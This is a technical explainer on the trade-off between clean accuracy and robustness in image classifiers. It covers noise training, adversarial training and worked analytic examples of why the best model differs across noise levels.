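# The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness across noise levels, and how to choose training noise

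## Clean accuracy, perturbation levels and training with noise

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. A network can be very accurate on pictures like those in its training set and still fail when a picture is altered, whether by grain from a camera sensor or by a change too faint for a person to notice that an attacker has computed to cause a mistake. Including such changes in training can make a network withstand them, but it often lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, and a network trained on one strength of alteration often does worse at other strengths.

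Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network design in several ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network with ordinary training classified 95.09% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 84.07% for the network trained against fairly strong attacks. Under attacks of that strength, the ordinary network classified no pictures correctly, while the other network classified 43.10% correctly.

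### Training by average loss

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1 and a change of 1 in the stored value becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. All the perturbation levels below are on this scale.

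For an image x, the network f with weights θ computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training needs a number for how wrong the scores are. This number is the loss, written L, and the usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

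$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

E is the average over image-label pairs from the data D. The computer takes a small batch of images (128 in Hou and Liu's experiments), calculates how the average loss changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. The formula above puts no weight on perturbed images unless D already contains them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from the observation that minimising the average loss often yields networks that an attacker can fool with a tiny change to the input.

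### Random noise and worst-case changes

The simplest random perturbation is Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each of the 3,072 pixel values. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.25, a typical change is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 of the 255 steps. Roughly a third of the values change by more than that, and about one in twenty by more than half the range, so the picture looks very grainy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that higher-resolution images can tolerate a larger σ before the noise destroys what distinguishes one class from another. A σ of 0.25 is therefore a harsher test on a thumbnail than on a full-size photograph.

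A worst-case perturbation has no bell curve. An attacker picks the change δ that does the most harm, subject to a limit ε on its size, and there are two common ways of measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

With an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, which *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives as the usual setting, a pixel value stored as 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128 and no further. The attacker may use that allowance on every value at once. The ℓ2 norm is the total length of the change, in the ordinary sense of distance:

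$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

σ and ε are both in pixel units, but their values are not directly comparable. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9, while a perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ allowance of 8/255 on every value has a length of only about 1.7. The noise is about eight times as long, yet the adversarial perturbation usually does far more damage to an ordinary network. The attacker chooses the sign of every small change so that their effects on the loss add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

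The two kinds also differ in how well anyone can measure them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough to estimate average behaviour under noise. Sampling does not work for the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An evaluator therefore has to search for the harmful change, and an unsuccessful search may only mean that the search was weak. (Some methods replace the search with a proof, in the form of a certified radius: a distance around an input within which the prediction provably does not change.)

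From here on, "perturbation level" means σ for random noise and ε for worst-case changes. Level zero is the clean image.

### Noise training and adversarial training

Noise training keeps the ordinary recipe and alters the images on the way in. Its loss has a second average, over the noise:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

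The expression N(0, σ²I) is shorthand for independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. For each batch:

1. Take labelled training images and choose a noise level σ.
2. Draw fresh noise at that level, add it to the images, and clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the loss on the noisy images with their original labels, and update the weights.

Because the noise is new each time, the network hardly ever trains on the same noisy picture twice. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) add noise to only half of each batch to protect clean accuracy, and either fix σ or draw it from a small set of values. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the noisy share of the CIFAR-10 training images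 from none to all, at levels they label mild (σ = 0.1), moderate (0.3) and strong (0.5). Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable with mild noise, but at the two higher levels it fell as the noisy share grew.

Noise can also be added to the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that combining input noise at σ = 0.25 with correlated noise at an inner layer protected against attacks better than either alone, particularly when the attacks were strong.

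Adversarial training replaces the average over noise with a maximum. In the form that Mądry and colleagues set out, the loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. No formula solves the inner problem for a neural network, so the training procedure approximates it by a search that goes by the name of projected gradient descent. For an ℓ∞ limit:

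1. Take labelled training images and move each one to a random point within ε of the original.
2. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small step α in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from where it started.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights so as to lower the loss on the images that come out, with their original labels.

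At ε = 8/255 the usual step size α is 2/255, so four steps are enough to go from the original image to the edge of the allowed range. The search might still miss the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the search finds about as bad a change as any search of its type would, though a rare worse one could still exist. Training this way is slow because every step of the search needs its own forward and backward pass through the network before the weights can be updated once.

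### Accuracy curves, bands and the two distributions

A single accuracy figure describes a network at one perturbation level. The accuracy curve plots accuracy against the perturbation level at test time, with clean accuracy at level zero. For worst-case changes, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define the curve in *Adversarial Frontiers* using δ*(x), the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image x. The curve's height at ε is the share of test images for which δ*(x) is larger than ε. This curve never rises as ε grows, because an attacker with a larger allowance can still use every smaller change. With random noise, accuracy can rise with the noise level σ, because a network trained only on very noisy images can score worse on clean ones. Cohen and colleagues observe that once σ is moderately high, clean and noisy images have almost nothing in common numerically. For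 both kinds of perturbation, the curves of two networks can cross, and which network is better then depends on the level.

A camera that works by day and by night shows why one noise level is seldom enough. Daylight pictures are nearly free of noise, but in the dark the sensor collects less light and noise makes up more of the signal. Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, photographed the same scale-model landscapes under a daylight reference and five standard night levels. Under a full moon the signal-to-noise ratio was 19 decibels, so the noise was roughly a ninth as strong as the picture. Under a moonless, overcast sky the ratio was −12.7 decibels, and the noise was about four times as strong as the picture. Gaussian noise at some σ represents only part of the change from day to night, because real night images differ from day images in more than noise. Wang, Yang and colleagues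 (2026), in *DarkDriving*, matched day and night pictures taken from a self-driving car and had to cover twelve arrangements of streetlights and headlights.

The band is the range of levels that a network is expected to meet in use. For the camera it runs from daylight to the darkest night in which anyone needs it to work. Within the band some levels are more frequent than others, and the test distribution p records how often each one occurs. The training distribution π records how often each level occurs during training. In the notation of Gnansambandam and Chan (2020), in *One Size Fits All*, let R(f | σ) be the average loss of network f at level σ. Then

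$$\text{training minimises}\;\int R(f\,|\,\sigma)\,\pi(\sigma)\,d\sigma, \qquad \text{use incurs}\;\int R(f\,|\,\sigma)\,p(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

The two expressions have the same form, but π and p are set separately. The conditions of use or the customer determine p, while the engineer chooses π. Training at a single σ puts all of π on that level, and keeping half of each batch clean puts half of π at level zero. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) includes networks trained at one level each (σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00) and a network trained with σ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

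Which of two networks is more accurate can depend on p, as an invented example shows. Suppose that network A, trained mostly on daylight pictures, is right 95% of the time by day, 80% at dusk and 40% at night. Network B, trained on equal shares of the three, is right 91%, 86% and 70% of the time. A shop camera that takes 90% of its pictures by day, 9% at dusk and 1% at night does better with A, at 93.1% against 90.3%. A car-park camera with shares of 50%, 20% and 30% does better with B, at 83.7% against 75.5%.

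Gnansambandam and Chan prove that the engineer should set the training distribution π equal to p, the distribution of noise levels in use, if only the average loss in use matters and training finds the true minimum. Often neither p nor the aim is so clear. The engineer won't know an attacker's ε in advance, and a good average can hide a poor result at a rare noise level, such as that of the one dark hour when the car-park camera has to recognise a person.

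Judging a result at one level requires a standard of comparison, because nobody can expect daylight accuracy from a picture that is mostly noise. The usual standard is the specialist, a network trained at a single level. Train one specialist for each level in the band, test each at its own level, and join the results: that is the specialist curve. The gap of a network f at level s is its distance below that curve,

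$$\text{gap}_f(s) = \text{accuracy of the specialist for } s \text{ at } s \;-\; \text{accuracy of } f \text{ at } s$$

with the two terms swapped where the measure is a loss. Hou and Liu's network trained at ε = 8/255 has a gap of 11.02 percentage points at level zero (95.09 less 84.07) and, by definition, none at 8/255. In theory a gap cannot be negative, since the specialist has only one level to care for. Trained networks are not perfect optimisers, and at ε = 4/255 the same network beat the specialist for that level by 0.2 points. The specialist curve belongs to a whole collection of networks, and a user could obtain it only by knowing the level of each incoming picture and switching to the matching specialist. For a single network the natural aim is to stay close to it everywhere. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023), on networks that clean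 up noisy images, turns this into a formula: find the network whose largest gap, over all levels, is as small as possible.

One open question is why raising one part of the accuracy curve so often lowers another. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that clean accuracy declined as the training ε grew, even with the whole training set available, and it is not obvious that a large enough network should have to lose accuracy at one level to gain it at another. Another open question is which π to train on when the level at test time varies or is unknown.

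## Why the best model for noisy inputs differs from the best model for clean ones

In two models simple enough to solve by hand, the best setting changes with the noise level even with unlimited data and perfect training. Real neural networks have a second problem, because a network trained at a single noise level may never be trained on anything resembling the inputs at another. The two causes have similar effects on an accuracy curve, but they need different remedies.

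### Shrinking a noisy measurement

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity y, such as how far a pixel's brightness lies above or below the average. Across many pixels, y follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ_y. The sensor adds noise, so the reading is x = y + ση, where η is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The estimator can only multiply the reading by a fixed number a, so its estimate of y is f(x) = ax. This model has an exact solution, so Gnansambandam and Chan use it to check their training algorithm.

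The best a is usually below 1. An unusually large reading is probably large partly because noise pushed it away from zero, so the best guess for y is somewhat closer to zero than the reading. The size of this adjustment depends on the amount of noise.

The error of the estimate is ax − y = aση − (1 − a)y. Square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because the noise is independent of y and both average zero, which leaves the risk, or mean squared error, at test level σ:

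$$R(a\,|\,\sigma) = (1-a)^2\sigma_y^2 + a^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the error from shrinking real variation along with the noise, and the second is the error from the noise that remains. Lowering *a* reduces the second term but raises the first, and only the second depends on σ.

Training averages this risk over the levels in the training distribution π. Since σ enters only as σ², the average depends on π through a single number, the mean squared noise s² = ∫σ²π(σ)dσ. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives −2(1 − a)σ_y² + 2as² = 0, and so

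$$a = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_y^2+s^2}$$

With σ_y = 10 and training noise s = 5, a = 100/125 = 0.8. On a noise-free reading, this estimator removes a fifth of the signal, for a risk of 0.2² × 100 = 4, while leaving the reading alone would give no error. The table lists the risks for three training levels, with the specialists on the diagonal.

| Training noise | a | Risk at σ = 0 | Risk at σ = 5 | Risk at σ = 10 |
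|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | **0** | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | **20** | 68 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 25 | 31.25 | **50** |

(Anyone who checks these numbers against the formula in Gnansambandam and Chan will get values a hundred times larger. Their printed risk has σ_y⁴ in front of the fraction where the derivation above gives σ_y². The power of four appears to be a slip: a mean squared error must have the units of y², and the rest of their expression has no units. A constant factor does not change which a is best.)

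Subtracting the specialist's risk from R(a | σ) gives the gap in a compact form. Writing a_σ for the specialist's multiplier at level σ,

$$\text{gap}(\sigma) = (\sigma_y^2+\sigma^2)\,(a-a_\sigma)^2$$

The gap is zero only where a = a_σ, that is, at σ = s. For a = 0.8 it is 100 × 0.2² = 4 at σ = 0 and 200 × 0.3² = 18 at σ = 10. Changing π cannot close both, because all it does is move a. Training on levels spread uniformly from 0 to 10 gives s² = 33.3 and a = 0.75, which cuts the risk at σ = 10 from 68 to 62.5 and raises the risk at zero from 4 to 6.25. Training on a half-and-half mixture of clean readings and readings at σ = 7.07 gives s² = 25, and so exactly the same estimator as training at σ = 5 throughout. (A later section works out which a keeps the largest gap as small as possible.)

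The model has one adjustable parameter, and its best value is different at each noise level. More training data would only give a more precise estimate of the same compromise between those values.

### A precise feature that noise destroys

In classification, unlike the single-measurement case, a model can choose between kinds of evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features (2019)* distinguishes robust features of an input from non-robust ones. Non-robust features predict the class well, but small changes to the input can reverse them. The paper studies this distinction with two classes that each follow a bell curve, and the same set-up can be used to study random noise.

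Let the two classes be equally common. Inputs of one class scatter around a point μ, and inputs of the other around −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes the scatter, which is the same for both classes. Gaussian noise at level σ adds σ² to the variance of every feature, so the total scatter becomes Σ + σ²I. A linear rule computes a weighted sum wᵀx and answers with its sign. For an input of the first class, that sum follows a bell curve with mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀ(Σ + σ²I)w, and the answer is right when the sum is positive. The accuracy is therefore

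$$\text{accuracy}(w\,|\,\sigma) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)\,w}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below z.

To find the best weights, write M = Σ + σ²I and v = M^{1/2}w. The fraction becomes vᵀ(M^{−1/2}μ)/‖v‖, which is the length of the fixed vector M^{−1/2}μ times the cosine of the angle between it and v. It is largest when the two point the same way, and turning v back into w gives

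$$w \propto (\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mu$$

Only the direction of w matters, since doubling every weight leaves the sign of the sum unchanged. For Gaussian classes at a fixed, known noise level σ, no curved rule does better than the best linear one.

In an example with two features, the coarse one has class means ±1 and standard deviation 1, so the classes overlap considerably. The fine one has class means ±0.3 and standard deviation 0.05. On clean inputs, the fine feature separates the classes almost perfectly, because its class means are six standard deviations from zero. Noise at σ = 0.5 raises its standard deviation to about 0.5, which puts its class means only about 0.6 standard deviations from zero. The same noise barely affects the coarse feature, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 1.12.

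The best weights follow. With no noise, the fine feature gets 120 times the weight of the coarse one. At σ = 0.5 it gets 1.5 times the weight, and at σ = 1 only 0.6 times. Putting each set of weights into the accuracy formula at each test level gives:

| Trained at | Test σ = 0 | Test σ = 0.5 | Test σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | **≈100%** | 73.0% | 62.1% |
| σ = 0.5 | 92.5% | **85.9%** | 75.9% |
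| σ = 1 | 88.1% | 84.6% | **77.9%** |

Every column has its maximum on the diagonal, so no training noise level is best at every test noise level. Compared with training at the matching noise level, training without noise lowers accuracy at σ = 0.5 by 12.9 points, while training at σ = 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Raising the training noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises accuracy at σ = 1 by only 2.0 points. Most of the benefit here comes from the first small amount of training noise, which stops the rule from relying almost entirely on the fine feature.

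The clean rule is right for clean inputs, where the fine feature is the better evidence and putting less weight on it would discard information. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) finds weights of the same form, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, for worst-case changes of limited ℓ2 length, where τ grows with the size of the change. Kumano interprets them the same way: features with little variance dominate when τ is small, and the variances stop mattering when τ is large.

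### Very heavy noise and the nearest class mean

As σ keeps growing, σ²I becomes much larger than Σ and the direction of the best weights approaches that of μ. In the limit, the rule is the sign of μᵀx, which picks the class whose mean is closer to x. It ignores how precise each feature is, because under that much noise all features are about equally imprecise. In the two-feature example, this limiting rule is 86.2% accurate on clean inputs, not far below the 88.1% of the rule for σ = 1.

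Wide neural networks also seem to become centroid classifiers when their training images are very noisy. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained small networks on three sets of greyscale images: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. They replaced each pixel in the training images, with probability p, by a random shade of grey, and tested the networks on clean images. With 80% of the pixels replaced, clean accuracy was still around 70% or higher on all three sets, compared with 10% for guessing.

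Their explanation starts from a standard approximation in which a very wide network's output for a new image is a weighted combination of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the new image is to each training image. When the training images are pure noise, on average they are all equally similar to the new one, and the output carries no information about the class. Let a small fraction 1 − p of the signal survive, and each similarity changes slightly, in proportion to the overlap between the new image and the clean version of that training image. Summed over a class, these small changes add up to the overlap with the class average. So the network picks the class i with the highest score

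$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,(\bar x^{\,i}_k-\bar x_k)$$

where d is the number of pixels, x̄ⁱ is the average clean image of class i, and x̄ is the average of all clean training images. The network has seen only corrupted pictures, yet the signal in its output depends on the clean averages. Depth, activation function and the type of noise change the size of the scores but leave the ranking of the classes alone, at least to leading order.

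A random background obscures this signal. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to (1 − p)² × d × (number of training images per class). This explains how a network can learn from images that look like static to a person, by pooling faint traces of the signal over many pixels and images. When the researchers varied the number of pixels and the number of images at p = 0.97, the ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to their product.

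The result applies to extreme noise, since measured accuracy began to depart from the nearest-class-mean prediction below about p = 0.9. For additive Gaussian noise, p = 0.9 means noise nine times as strong as the variation in the picture itself. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so this would correspond to σ above 2, well beyond the 0.12 to 1.00 that people usually train with. How much clean accuracy remains also depends on the data. Class averages separate digits fairly well, because digits are centered in the frame and examples of the same digit look alike. They would separate photographs of dogs and cats much less well, because the animals can face any direction against any background.

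### When one model is best at every level

There is no trade-off when the best weights point in the same direction at every noise level. The simplest case is Σ = cI, where the features are uncorrelated and all have variance c. Then (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ = μ/(c + σ²), which points along μ for every σ. Noise still lowers this rule's accuracy, but no other rule does better at any noise level, so training with noise does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

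Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data vary independently, each with its own variance. Kumano defines r as the number of distinct variances among the directions that contribute to μ. If r = 1, all these directions have the same variance λ, so adding noise changes the best weights from μ/λ to μ/(λ + σ²), which only rescales them all equally. If r ≥ 2, noise shrinks the weights on low-variance directions more than the others, which changes the best rule. Kumano proves that, for the worst-case changes he studies, ordinary training reaches the best possible robust error when r = 1 but falls short of it when r ≥ 2, even with unlimited data. In the two-feature example, r = 2. Photographs are surely far from r = 1, since broad patches of light and dark vary much more from picture to picture than fine texture does.

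Even when the classes have equal variances, the best rule changes with the noise level if one class is more common than the other. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification (2020)* gives the best clean rule for unit variance as the sign of xᵀμ − q/2, where q is the logarithm of the ratio of the second class's share to the first's. Repeating the calculation with total variance 1 + σ² moves the cut-off to (1 + σ²)q/2 but leaves the direction of the weights unchanged. The cut-off moves because a noisier input carries less information about the class, so the known class shares should count for more.

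The effect can be small. Suppose a single feature has class means of ±1 and unit variance, and the first class makes up 90% of inputs. The best cut-off for clean inputs is −1.10, which classifies 93.0% of them correctly. The best cut-off for noise with σ = 1 is −2.20, which gives 91.1% accuracy on clean inputs, little better than the 90% from always predicting the more common class. On inputs with σ = 1 noise, the −2.20 cut-off gives 90.9% accuracy and the −1.10 cut-off gives 88.5%.

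A model can also avoid the conflict by using a different rule at each noise level. If it receives σ along with the input, it can switch to the weights of that level's specialist and match the specialist's performance exactly. If it does not, the best it can do is estimate the probability of each level from the input. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (Shen, 2026) gives the solution for denoising, which is to average the estimates of all the levels' specialists, weighting each by the probability of its level given the input.

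In the shrinkage model, inferring the noise level from a single reading x helps only slightly. If σ = 0 and σ = 10 are equally likely, a reading of 30 is evidence for noise, because it is three standard deviations from the mean without noise and about two with it. The best multiplier is therefore 0.57 for that reading, compared with 0.79 for readings close to zero. An estimator with a fixed multiplier a cannot make this adjustment, but even one that does is often wrong about the noise level.

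The two-feature classifier can do better if its weights depend on the input. On clean inputs, the absolute value of the fine feature is almost always between 0.15 and 0.45. A rule can use the sign of the fine feature inside that range and the weights for σ = 1 outside it. This rule has a clean accuracy above 99.9% and an accuracy of 73.1% at σ = 1, for an average of 86.5%, while no fixed pair of weights averages more than 84.4%. Its accuracy at σ = 1 is still below the 77.9% that the σ = 1 weights reach alone, because about 22% of noisy inputs land in the clean range by chance and nothing about them shows that they are noisy.

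The noise level is much easier to estimate from many readings that share it. For an image of 3,072 independent values, each with σ_y = 10, the average squared reading is close to σ_y² + σ², so subtracting σ_y² gives an estimate of σ². If the true σ is 5, the resulting estimate of σ is typically between 4.7 and 5.3. An estimator that computes its multiplier from this estimate has a risk within 0.07 of the specialist's at σ = 0, 5 and 10, whereas the risk of the fixed a = 0.8 was 4 above the specialist's at σ = 0 and 18 above it at σ = 10. The trade-off nearly disappears without any change to the data or any outside information.

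That calculation assumes that every image has the same σ_y, and high dimension would not help without some such assumption. An image with σ_y² = 125 and no noise has the same distribution as one with σ_y² = 100 and σ = 5. The right multiplier is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, but they cannot be told apart however many pixels they have. Shen shows more generally that variation in the signal can imitate a change in the noise. He measures the variety of possible signals by a number k, which is small when they fill only a thin part of the space of all inputs. The mean squared error of the best estimate of the noise level is then of order 1/d + k²/d², up to logarithmic factors. The second term, which comes from the variety of signals, begins to dominate once k exceeds roughly √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Shen also shows that signals can fill the whole space and still allow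 a good estimate if their overall spread is tightly controlled, as it is when σ_y is fixed.

Real images probably leave the level visible. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, point to several findings that natural images occupy few dimensions relative to their pixel count, and to denoisers that rival the ones that receive σ without receiving it themselves. In an artificial test they used signals that varied in only two dimensions. When the inputs had two dimensions as well, estimates of σ scattered widely and generating new samples by repeated denoising failed. With 500 input dimensions it worked. (Ways of building a network around this have a section of their own below.)

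If a large enough classifier can infer the noise level from the input, it could avoid the conflict in the table above by applying one rule to clean images and another to noisy ones. In practice, networks trained with noise still lose clean accuracy, which suggests that there is another cause as well.

### Levels that the network never saw

Cohen and colleagues remark that clean and noisy images have almost nothing in common numerically, and the length of the noise explains why. The squares of the d noise values in an image average about σ², so the length of the whole perturbation is close to σ√d, which is 13.9 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example at σ = 0.25. The standard deviation of that length is only about σ/√2, or 0.18, so nearly every noisy copy of an image lies at a distance between 13.3 and 14.4 from the original. The chance that the noise has less than half its typical length is below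 one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

The noise in each single pixel is most likely to be near zero, but the whole perturbation is almost never short, because that would require thousands of independent draws to be small together. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes the noisy copies as lying close to the surface of a sphere around the clean image, with a radius of 5.54 for σ = 0.1. A network trained only at σ = 0.25 therefore gets its examples from a thin shell of radius 13.9 and sees practically none at 5.54 or at zero. Noisy copies of other images don't supply the missing examples. Random noise is almost at right angles to the difference between any two images, so a noisy copy of one image is at least about as far from every other clean image as it is from its own original. Clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 shortens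 the noise somewhat, but the noisy copy is still far from the clean image.

Training doesn't constrain the network's behaviour inside the shell. Two networks could agree on every noisy image at σ = 0.25, and so have the same training loss, but disagree on every clean image. Which network training produces depends on the architecture and the optimiser. The linear rules of the previous pages don't have this problem, because a linear rule's outputs on noisy images determine its weights, and therefore its outputs on clean images.

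*Training Image Derivatives (2023)* reports results that look like missing coverage, where a network does badly at noise levels it was not trained on. Its networks had to recover a list of numbers from the image those numbers determine, and the training images carried Gaussian noise at σ = 0.055. With larger networks, the error on noisy training inputs slowly fell, while the error on clean test inputs and on inputs at other noise levels rose. Training did not constrain the networks at those other levels, so fitting one level more closely could easily have made them worse elsewhere. A conflict between levels would not explain the result, because a larger network has more room to treat the levels differently, which should ease the conflict.

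A gap in the training data is not always harmful. In the experiments of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, networks trained only on heavily corrupted digits were more accurate on clean digits than on corrupted ones. They had learned to compare each image with class averages, which is easier when the image is clean. They were still less accurate on clean digits than networks trained on clean images, which can learn a better rule. On the same digits, the best training corruption for any given test corruption was close to the test corruption itself.

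If a network does poorly on clean images only because its training set covered them too thinly, mixing in a small share of clean images should restore most of its clean accuracy with little loss under noise, since the same network can handle both. If the noise levels call for different weights, as they do for the two-feature classifier with fixed weights, a small share of clean images moves the weights only a little, and any gain in clean accuracy lowers accuracy on noisy inputs. Coverage also seems to matter a good deal for networks trained mostly on clean images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that making as few as 5% of the training images noisy substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images.

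## Worst-case perturbations and whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

For worst-case changes, the height of the accuracy curve at ε is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever change of size up to ε an attacker makes. Researchers disagree about whether a model has to give up clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy. A theorem rules out having high levels of both for one simple distribution of inputs, but there are several arguments that photographs need not behave like that distribution.

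### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature agrees with the label with probability p, and each of d further features follows a bell curve whose mean leans very slightly towards the label:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,\,1)$$

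When η is small, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of thousands of them predicts it very accurately. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the ℓ∞ limit used in the earlier sections.

The theorem covers attacks of size ε ≥ 2η and any p of at least one half. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). (Here δ is an error rate and not a perturbation.)

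To prove it, let the attacker subtract 2ηy from every weak feature and leave x₁ alone. The weak features of an input with label +1 now follow exactly the distribution that belongs to label −1, and the other way round. Sort the clean inputs by whether x₁ is right. Let A be the classifier's error rate on the inputs where x₁ is right, a share p of the total, and B its error rate on the rest. Then

$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B$$

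Take an input with label +1 whose x₁ is right, and attack it. It now has x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of −1, so it looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier has to answer both in the same way, and that answer is correct for the attacked input whenever it is an error for the clean one. Its accuracy on attacked inputs of this sort is therefore B. The same argument gives accuracy A on attacked inputs whose x₁ is wrong, so

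$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pB + (1-p)A \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pA+(1-p)B\big) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The middle step works because p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p when p is at least one half. The proof places no limit on the size of the classifier or the amount of training data, and it holds even if the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly.

The proof also shows that a classifier cannot avoid the trade-off by inferring the noise level from the input and switching rules, as it could with random noise. Attacked inputs are distributed like clean inputs of the other class, so nothing in the input shows that an attack took place.

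With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the rule that uses only x₁ has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. An attack of size ε shifts that average by ε towards the wrong side, so predicting y from its sign has accuracy Φ(100(0.03 − ε)). That is 99.9% at ε = 0, 93.3% at 0.015 and 50% at 0.03. The rule that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy for any ε below 1, because such an attack can't change the sign of x₁. It becomes the more accurate rule once ε exceeds about 0.0136, which is less than one seventieth of the standard deviation of a single weak feature.

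A rule that combines x₁ with the weak features does better than one that uses either alone. For an expected attack of size ε below η, the rule should treat the weak features as if their mean were η − ε and combine them with x₁ by adding log-odds. It adds log 19 ≈ 2.94 times the sign of x₁ to 2(η − ε) times the sum of the weak features, and predicts the sign of the total. No classifier has higher robust accuracy at that ε, because shifting every weak feature by ε toward the wrong class produces the distribution for which this rule is optimal, and no other attack of that size lowers the rule's accuracy more.

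| Rule | Clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| x₁ alone | 95.00% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Both, weighted for clean inputs | 99.95% | 97.0% | 66.9% | 0.6% |
| Both, weighted for ε = 0.015 | 99.89% | 97.9% | 80.3% | 2.1% |

Robustness at ε = 0.015 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.06 points, and almost all of the loss occurs at larger ε. The best rule for ε = 0.02 has 99.7% clean accuracy, and the best rule for ε = 0.025 has 97.6%. From ε = 0.03 on, the attacker can centre the weak features on zero for both classes, which erases their information. The most robust rule then uses only x₁ and has 95% accuracy.

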